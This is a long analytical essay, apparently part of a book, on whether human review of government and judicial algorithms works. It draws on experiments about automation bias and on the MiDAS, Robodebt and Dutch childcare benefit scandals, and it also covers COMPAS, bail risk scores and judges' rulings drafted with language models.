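Few people who write oversight rules seem to have considered this research. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on such oversight from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American tools that score the risk posed by defendants or the risk to children. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input.

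Green first finds that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Agencies can easily avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal human approval. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and in most of the research he reviews, they reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, although nobody had told them to follow it.

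The "meaningful" policies are more demanding and suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh its advice against everything else she knows. Green replies that most officials in high-stakes settings can already disagree, and that understanding has proved surprisingly unhelpful. In several experiments, people who received an explanation trusted the system more even when it was wrong. This could happen in the father's case. An explanation such as "income for the quarter was above the limit" is true, clear and relevant, but it gives the officer no reason to wonder why the father was paid so much at once.

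*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to check. A link to the employer's pay record might be easy enough to check, but a list of forty numerical weights probably would not be.

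The second finding is that oversight policies protect flawed systems from criticism. Austria's public employment service had an algorithm for sorting job seekers, which it praised as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Green thinks this lets an agency take credit for the machine when things go well and blame the staff when they don't.

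Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it in a largely Black city although it was known to perform badly on Black faces. The investigators had done sloppy work, but they were also held responsible for their leaders' decision to use the system.

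This second finding would matter even if reviewers were better at their job, because the people who buy a system could still shift responsibility onto the reviewers. But an agency with human reviewers doesn't have to do this. Green's remedy would require agencies to justify a system publicly before using it, and they could do that while still having an officer read the files.

### Reviewers who correct the wrong things

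In experiments, people often follow machines too closely, a tendency called "automation bias", but they also ignore good advice. The more consistent problem is that they are poor at telling which advice to ignore.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. For each profile, a student could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average, typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. Some students had to accept the estimate they had chosen, while others could adjust it.

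Students who could not adjust the model's estimate chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Being able to adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points and made students more confident in the result, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The option to adjust was a weak safeguard because students were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was far off than when it was nearly right. When they did intervene in the bad cases, they tended to make smaller changes, according to the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*.

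The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, and they could not find out more about the person in the profile. Officials might do better because of their training, or worse because of their workload.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, only the third of which included officials. They asked participants to decide about a teacher whose predicted performance conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to accept advice that fits existing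 beliefs *selective adherence*.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no automation bias, but they also showed no selective adherence. The researchers suspect a temporary cause, because they ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when civil servants had been reading about discrimination by algorithm. If they are right, a scandal can make officials more careful, though we don't know for how long, and the result is not evidence that officials are generally fairer than other people.

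The largest of these studies tested professionals outside government. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed. About a third decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

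Participants followed the two systems equally often, so the warning did not make them more careful with the discriminatory one. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most of them would have earned more by following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

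Although the AI's influence was weak, it changed who lost out. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. So a reviewer who often disagrees with a system, and therefore seems independent, can still pass on its bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), presenting the study for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

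Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thirteen of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They mostly did not think of themselves as professionals whose duties outrank an employer's orders.

The timing of the advice also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in simulated cases, with advice from a supposed AI arriving either before or after they gave their own judgement. Wrong advice affected their judgements and did the most damage when they saw it first. Green likewise mentions evidence that people do better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. A benefits office could hide the software's proposal until the officer has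 recorded her own view. But this would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save, and an office that bought it to clear a backlog may be unwilling to give up that time.

Spatola reports that, over time, people relied more on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that supported their own thinking. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors. He summarises his research in an opinion article that gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to know how large the effect was. If it holds in offices, a two-week trial will overstate how well human review works after two years.

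All this creates a difficulty for the fourth premise, that a person either judges a case or does not. Suppose the officer reads the father's whole file, but only after seeing "stop from April" at the top of the screen. She has done more than sign, but perhaps less than judge for herself. One way to find out is to give the same file to several officers, half with a proposal to stop and half with a proposal to continue. If most officers agree with whichever proposal they see, the proposal is determining the decision, however carefully they read. If the proposal changes few of their answers, they are judging for themselves. Most real offices would probably fall somewhere in between, and so would the answers their officers could give to the family.

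### What the laboratory leaves out

In most of these experiments, the reviewer had no more information than the machine. The students had the same profiles, and the professionals had the same six facts about each applicant, so it is not surprising that they added little to the statistical model. But the best reason to have an officer is that she can get information the model lacks, for example by telephoning the father.

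Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a test outside the laboratory. Its child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a score that predicts whether a child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and her co-authors compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones, and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Staff could not have known about the fault, but they had other information about the family. Green acknowledges this evidence, though he thinks most research points the other way.

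Staff there were still susceptible to the tool's influence. Virginia Eubanks, who observed the same office for her book *Automating Inequality*, described workers who felt tempted to revise their own estimates of risk to match the model's. People can resist a machine's large errors while their judgments of ordinary cases gradually move toward its estimates.

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer credit based on expert interviews and discussions, proposes adding "special case handling" to the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues described. This suggests that a person may be most useful when a case does not fit the form, as the father's doesn't. But the officer has to notice that the father's case is special after the software has presented it as ordinary.

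In a 2024 review, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. So a reviewer is likely to improve decisions if she has information the system lacks, and to make them worse if she is only giving a second opinion on the same data.

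### How a reviewer can add errors

Even an attentive reviewer can increase the number of wrong decisions. In a hypothetical benefits office, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An officer reviews them all, correcting 15 of the wrong ones and leaving 35. She also overturns 38 of the 950 right ones, which is only 4 per cent. The office now makes 35 + 38 = 73 wrong decisions instead of 50.

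The officer has changed 53 recommendations, and a manager who counted only her interventions might think she was doing a thorough job. The trouble is that the right recommendations outnumber the wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small tendency to overturn good advice produces many errors. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those she corrects, and *f* the share of right ones she overturns, her review reduces errors only when

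*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

With *e* at 5 per cent, the officer reduces errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. She overturns 30 per cent of wrong recommendations and 4 per cent of right ones, which makes her seven and a half times as likely. At those rates, her review would reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than about 12 per cent of the time. If the software got 300 of the 1,000 cases wrong, she would cut the errors to 238, but if it got only 10 wrong, she would raise them to about 47. The last figure assumes she stayed equally alert when errors were rarer, which research on vigilance gives us reason to doubt.

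How often a reviewer agrees with a system is a poor test of whether the review is real, yet some official guidance relies on it. Green notes that data protection authorities have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. The CJEU's reasoning about SCHUFA could support the same inference. An officer could pass such a test by overturning every twentieth recommendation without reading it. In the invented office, that would leave about 95 wrong decisions, the worst result so far.

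Counting errors also treats them as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations were proposals to stop a benefit. Without the officer, 50 families wrongly lose their rent money. With her, 35 do, and 38 other families keep money they weren't entitled to. Many people would accept that exchange, and a legislature could reasonably prefer it. But if the software also proposed grants, the 38 errors could instead be families the officer wrongly refused. Whether review protects people depends on which errors it adds, so an office can't tell from the total number of errors alone.

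Time also matters. If the officer must clear the 1,000 files in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each, which is enough to read a name, an amount and a proposal but not to telephone anyone.

Where review does not improve accuracy, the case for it here rests on accountability. An office might defend 23 extra errors in every 1,000 decisions as acceptable if someone can explain each decision. Those errors harm particular families, and the defence works only if the officer can actually give the explanations. An officer who took ten minutes over each file could do so, but one with 29 seconds can't, and she still adds the errors. Neither accuracy nor accountability then justifies having her review the decisions.

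### Three public systems that went wrong

Public scandals are weaker evidence than experiments of how well people review machines' output, because nobody assigned the cases at random and we hear mainly about failures, but they are better evidence of what happens after a failure. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands put staff at different points in the process, and in all three the authorities eventually had to explain their actions.

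| | Michigan's MiDAS | Australia's Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Accused people of unemployment benefit fraud | Claimed that people owed money to the welfare agency | Picked out applications for closer checks |
| Role of staff | None in some cases, some involvement in others | Little or none before a debt was raised | Reviewed the files it picked out |
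| Main forums | Courts | Courts and a Royal Commission | Parliament and the data protection authority |
| What followed | Refunds and a settlement | Refunds, settlements, findings against named officials | The government resigned and promised compensation |

Michigan started using MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the reports differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest. In some cases the system spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks, so a person who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have earned wages while claiming.

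The error rate was 93 per cent for the 22,000 or so findings made by computer alone and 44 per cent for those involving staff, but this difference doesn't establish that staff halved the errors. The cases that reached staff may have been different from the start, for instance because those claimants had answered the questionnaire. The figures also cover only accusations that the agency went on to make, so they leave out any false ones that staff stopped and any true ones they dismissed. Still, with 44 per cent of the findings involving staff wrong, a worker had no reason to believe an accusation against him just because a person had been involved.

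The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone and, in a 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit, agreed not to resume the practice. It refunded about $21 million, and the governor moved its director to another post. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that wrongly accused workers could sue the state for damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. This was liability more than accountability, because the workers received money, years late, but nobody had to tell each of them why the agency had accused them of fraud.

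Australia's Robodebt scheme removed staff checks altogether. Welfare staff used to investigate differences between the income a person reported and tax office records, sometimes by asking the employer. From 2015 the government automated this work, and the number of cases grew from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The system divided a person's annual income by 26, as though they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

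In an invented example of the mistake, a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits from January to June. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she earned nothing. The agency then tells her she was overpaid, and she must prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer that closed years ago.

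Automation made this worse mainly by reducing the work involved. Officers had sometimes averaged incomes before, but they could not have done it to hundreds of thousands of people. The system was not hard to understand. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not say so. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The people in those cases had their debts judged by a person, but the department neither appealed against the rulings nor changed the scheme, and everyone else kept receiving letters.

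The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 a judge approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the former minister Scott Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In a sealed chapter, it referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

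Robodebt is also the case in which officials answered most fully as individuals. The Royal Commission questioned ministers and department heads in public about what they had known and why they had not stopped the scheme. The public service commission later found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken its code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025. All of these officials answered for the policy, but nobody could be asked about the decision in a particular woman's case because no officer had made it.

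Of the three cases, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the hardest to reconcile with the view that keeping a person in the process is the solution. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of being wrong, and sent those with the highest scores to an official. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

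The officials knew that the system had flagged a file as suspicious, but not why, so they could not dismiss a weak reason or notice that nationality had contributed to the score. Hiding the reason could in principle be an advantage, since scientists often withhold information from people who assess evidence so that it won't influence them. But a properly blind review would also have hidden the score and mixed the flagged files with ordinary ones.

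Along with the model, human decisions made without individual judgement caused much of the harm. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents who could not document a small part of their costs to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Courts upheld that reading until 2019. Special anti-fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, assuming that most of them were cheating.

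A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the judges as well as the tax authority. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each and resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and formed the next government. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, and the money stayed within the government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case.

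At least one official had judged the matter correctly. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the benefits service, wrote a memo saying that the service had wronged a group of parents and ought to compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and parliament did not see it until 2020. Palmen could have answered the parents' questions, but they didn't know she existed, and she had no power to give them their money back.

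## Judges who use risk scores and machine-drafted rulings

Judges have the power that Palmen lacked. The parties know the judge's name, and her ruling settles what happens to them.

A judge normally hears the case in public and signs her reasons, which a higher court can reject, but removing her is deliberately hard. Only Congress can remove an American federal judge, by impeachment. Many state judges, including those in Kentucky and Wisconsin, face voters, so a judge's career can end if a defendant she released commits a notorious crime. The government may not tell a judge how to rule, although it is a party to every criminal case and would be a party if the father sued the benefits office.

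Software can bring the government's view back into the courtroom. Many American courts use *risk scores*, which estimate from a person's record how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Before trial, a score may help a judge decide whether to release a defendant on a promise to return or to demand *cash bail*, money he must deposit to go free. Some judges also see scores at sentencing. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose a commercial tool called COMPAS for its own staff in 2012, and sentencing judges came to see its results too. A prosecutor acting for the state could then cite a score from a tool the state's prison department had chosen.

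### One factor among several

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS risk assessment put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years under supervision.

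Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats its formula as a trade secret. Loomis could check the answers that went into his score, such as how often police had arrested him, but not how the tool weighed them. He argued that this secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that a court should not base an individual's sentence on a score built from data about groups.

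In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis and let judges consider COMPAS risk scores within limits. A judge may use a score to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it can't be the determinative factor. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and she must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must include warnings about the scoring method's trade secrecy, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, and research suggesting that such scores may wrongly rate minority offenders as riskier.

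These limits are hard to keep apart in practice. A judge who concludes that an offender can't safely live in the community has usually concluded that he should go to prison, which is the decision the score must not determine. The law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, all else being equal, a high score will make prison more likely, regardless of the warnings.

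Requiring independent reasons doesn't solve this. Loomis's judge later said that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that. He may have been right, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, as the shoppers who praised identical stockings were. A judge torn between probation and prison could choose prison because of the score. She could then cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, which were in the file all along, and an appeal court would find nothing missing from her reasons.

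Two members of the court agreed with the result but wanted the ruling to go further. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though only the sentencing judge could know whether she had kept to that distinction. Shirley Abrahamson made the more useful proposal that sentencing judges be required to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would give an appeal court reasoning to review. Abrahamson also complained that her own court did not understand COMPAS. It had refused a brief that Northpointe offered to file, then asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers.

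### What a score changes

A court can study how risk scores affect decisions by withholding them from judges in some cases and comparing the results, since nobody can rerun a single sentencing without the score. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from 2017 to 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score based on age and criminal history. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge the printout, which included a recommendation, only if the case number was even.

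*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. Judges released 705 of 948 defendants without cash bail when they had the printout, and 705 of 943 when they didn't. The score had little overall effect, though it may have made decisions milder for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later examined whether the printouts improved judges' decisions. It counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well without it, and release as a mistake if he then missed court or was arrested again. We can't observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved, so the error rate is unknown both with and without the printouts. But because the printouts were in effect given out at random, the researchers could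 estimate the difference between the two rates, and they found no significant improvement. Following the PSA in every case would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. A language model also did worse than the judge, though a 2024 result is weak evidence about current models.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same research group's trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where the pattern of disagreement was very different. The table gives shares of all cases in each group (the Utah figures for agreement on cash bail are the remainder after subtracting the other three).

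| Judge's decision and PSA's advice | Wisconsin, judge without PSA | Wisconsin, judge with PSA | Utah, judge without PSA | Utah, judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Judge releases, PSA advises cash | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge demands cash, PSA advises release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

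The PSA was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin and far more lenient than the judges in Utah. It assigns risk points the same way everywhere, but each place writes its own rules for turning points into a recommendation, so the recommendation reflects local policy as well as a prediction. Utah's judges released about 18 per cent of defendants without the PSA and 24 per cent with it. They made these decisions from paper files. No lawyer spoke for either side, and a police officer supplied the account of the arrest, so the public hearing that is supposed to hold judges accountable did not take place at this stage.

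Utah's judges overruled most of the risk score's recommendations to release defendants, so their review was much more than nominal approval. But a judge who demands cash bail from nearly everyone may not be reading the files closely either.

Since 2002, Virginia has given judges a risk assessment when they sentence people for drug, fraud and theft offences, hoping to keep the least risky out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that the policy did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In an earlier version, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, but this effect seemed to fade as judges used the scores less.

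When the judges departed from the scores, they tended to be lenient with young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more. This is an error if the only aim is prediction, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they think a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old. A judge who overrides the score for that reason is judging blame, which the score doesn't measure, and she can explain her reason in open court.

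### Advice that takes the blame

Kentucky's judges reacted much more strongly. Within a day of an arrest there, a court employee telephoned a judge to describe the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The employee could mention whether the state's risk checklist rated the defendant low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law left the checklist unchanged but directed judges to set no money bail for people rated low or moderate. Judges could override that advice by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

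Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The checklist ran from 0 to 24 points, and "high" risk began at 14. People with 13 points were almost as risky as people with 14, but after June 2011 the advice to be lenient applied only to the first group. Using about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, Albright compared the gap between the two groups before and after the law.

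The law also required the employee to mention the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to the rating rather than the recommendation. Albright estimated that judges had already used the rating in about 80 per cent of cases, and adjusted for the rest. She concluded that the recommendation alone raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off. She also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a checklist that they were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

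If the advice told judges nothing new about the defendants, why did they follow it? Albright's explanation starts from the fact that a judge's mistakes are only visible in one direction. If she releases a man and he robs someone, the newspapers can blame her. If she jails a man who would have stayed at home, nobody will ever know. In a slightly simplified form of Albright's model, the judge demands money when

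*p* × *C* > *q* × *D*.

Here *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if she is lenient, and *C* is the damage to her reputation if that happens. *q* is the chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, and *D* is the harm to her from jailing him. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.5, *D* is 1 and *C* is 4. Then *pC* is 0.8 and *qD* is 0.5, so she demands money. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If he robs someone, she can say that she followed the recommendation, which might cut *C* to 2. That lowers *pC* to 0.4, so she releases him even though his risk hasn't changed.

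"Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," Albright says in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Her results fit this account but don't prove it, because she tests it against only one alternative, the theory that recommendations work by informing judges' predictions. Even if no blame shifted, judges might have been lenient because they respected a policy the legislature had passed, or because the law now required them to give a reason for demanding money but not for releasing someone.

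If Albright is right, the fourth premise is incomplete. Kentucky's judges may have judged every case, as it requires, and still become less answerable because they could point to the recommendation. The recommendation would then have protected the judges from blame, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for an automated system.

It is hard to see this as simply a loss, however. Before the law, about 90 per cent of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges were lenient in only 32 per cent of all cases. Fear of blame was probably keeping some harmless people in jail. This suggests that accountability does not always improve decisions, because the public was holding judges to account for releasing dangerous people but not for jailing harmless ones. The blame also moved somewhere sensible, to the legislators who set the recommendation. Kentucky's voters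 know what the recommendation is, and they can question those legislators and vote them out. When a Wisconsin judge points to COMPAS, the blame moves towards a company that won't disclose its formula and that no voter can remove.

Advice can also make judges harsher. If the tool recommends jail and the judge releases the defendant anyway, she is more exposed to blame than she would be without the tool. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A judge facing re-election would be aware of that risk. Courts could reduce the pressure to follow a recommendation by requiring a short reason for following it as well as for rejecting it. At present, in a system like Kentucky's, the person who writes the recommendation also decides which choice a judge can make without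 explaining herself.

The broader effect on jails is uncertain. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac concluded that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. That is compatible with Albright's result, because some of the people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Albright reported in a 2024 version of her paper that Black defendants gained less from the advice than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants followed it less often.

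### Judges who overrule the machine

Most judges in one large American city overruled risk scores badly, even though a judge who does so at some risk to herself looks like the professional this argument is meant to protect. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in the city, where defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random. It compared each judge's decisions with what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen the same number of defendants to release. For 90 per cent of judges, fewer of the defendants released by the algorithm would have missed court or been arrested again. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

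The other 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm. They had the same information on paper as their colleagues and overruled the tool about as often in similar cases, but they differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addictions and money troubles, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a violent crime, even though that arrest had nothing to do with the defendants before them.

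This seems to contradict the Wisconsin trial, where judges did better than the score, but the two studies used different tools and measured different things. The PSA did worse in Wisconsin partly because its recommendations were too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed that problem by holding each judge's release rate fixed, so they measured only how well judges and the algorithm ranked people by risk. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend the wrong cutoff.

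Appeals are as likely to miss this as they were to miss the differences between asylum judges, because a judge in the best tenth and one who does no better than chance can both write "the defendant has no fixed address" and sound reasonable. Comparing judges across many cases is risky in France, where a 2019 law forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges in published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide, with penalties of up to five years in prison. French judges feared, with some reason, that litigants would use the data to seek out sympathetic courts. But the law also stops the public from finding out which judges need help.

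### Rulings the judge didn't write

A risk score gives a judge a number, but she still has to explain her decision. A language model can also write the explanation. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that had been drafted with the help of language models.

Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company. The company's lawyers then wrote to him that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of several cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. He replaced the order, and when the state asked for an explanation, he attributed the mistakes to clerical error.

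The judges explained more fully in October, in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the committee that oversees the courts. Neals wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers, and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that his staff had published it before he finished reviewing it. Neals made his ban on such use a written policy. Wingate now requires a second person to check every draft, with printed copies of the cases it cites. Grassley published the letters and praised the judges for their honesty.

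Accountability was uneven. Both judges accepted responsibility, and neither blamed the software. But the people affected by Wingate's order first heard that the errors were clerical, and the true explanation went to a senator with no power over the case. The errors were also unusually easy to detect, because lawyers can look up a quotation and find that it doesn't exist. As models invent fewer sources, an unread ruling will become harder to tell from a careful one, and nobody will have a reason to question it.

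The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that lets judges and staff experiment with AI, but tells them to check its output and warns them not to delegate case decisions to it. California went further that summer, adopting a rule that requires state courts either to ban generative AI or to have a written policy on its use.

Other judges have signed orders with false citations that came from outside their own staff. A Georgia judge refused to reopen a divorce case in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the state's Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judge who signed it faced no consequence beyond having it thrown out.

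### Has she given reasons?

Suppose the father's case reaches a judge, who must decide whether stopping his benefit was "unreasonable". She uploads the file to a language model and receives four clear pages explaining why the office was right. She reads them, agrees and signs.

Judges have long signed words that other people wrote. Law clerks draft many American opinions, and in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) the US Supreme Court held that findings copied word for word from the winning side's lawyers still count as the court's own, although it disapproved of the practice. If rulings were legitimate only when judges wrote them, a large part of existing case law would be illegitimate. A signed ruling also serves some of the purposes of giving reasons, regardless of who wrote it, because a party can appeal against it and later litigants can cite it.

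A better test is whether the judge reached a decision before consulting the machine. In 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, ruled that an insurer should cover an autistic child's therapy costs, and included in the judgment ChatGPT's answers to legal questions he had asked it. Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld his use of ChatGPT the following year, largely because he had reached and justified his decision before asking. It also told the judiciary to write guidelines. In October 2025 an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction because it could not tell how much of the reasoning was the trial judge's. He had left in the ruling a line from a chatbot offering him a passage ready to copy and paste. The appeal court ordered a new trial before a different judge.

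The father's judge is closer to the Argentine case, even though she read every word. She saw a persuasive argument for one side before forming a view, and a model asked to justify the opposite result would probably have produced four equally clear pages. A law clerk could also argue either side, but a clerk who has read the file and thinks the result is wrong will often say so, and the judge can ask him what troubled him about the factory. Judges also sometimes change their minds because an opinion "won't write", meaning that their reasons turn out to be inadequate once written down. A judge who leaves the drafting to a model loses that warning, because the model can nearly always produce a persuasive opinion.

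A judge's signature on a machine-drafted ruling doesn't by itself show that she gave reasons. She did if she could explain, without the draft in front of her, why a quarter's back pay should or shouldn't count as income, and what would have changed her mind. Appeal courts can't easily check this because they rely on the written text, and machines can now produce the fluent prose that used to be at least weak evidence that somebody had thought about the case. It would help if judges disclosed how they used AI. In a British tax case in 2025, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall stated that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents, and that he had evaluated the evidence and made the decision himself. With a statement like this, the parties then know where to look for errors.

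Haselager, the philosopher who warned about judges having to justify departures from a machine, also wanted tools that argue against a line of reasoning as well as tools that follow it, according to National Magazine. The judge in the father's case could write her own conclusion first and then ask the model for the best objections. This would take more work than signing the draft, so a court that bought the software to save time might not encourage it.

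### The case for letting the machine decide

Courts are often too slow to provide the accountability their defenders praise. India's courts had more than 50 million pending cases in 2025. A worker who waits eight years for a ruling on unpaid wages has no judge's reasoning to read and no decision to appeal until then. The delay can also decide the case, since he may run out of money and settle for whatever the employer offers.

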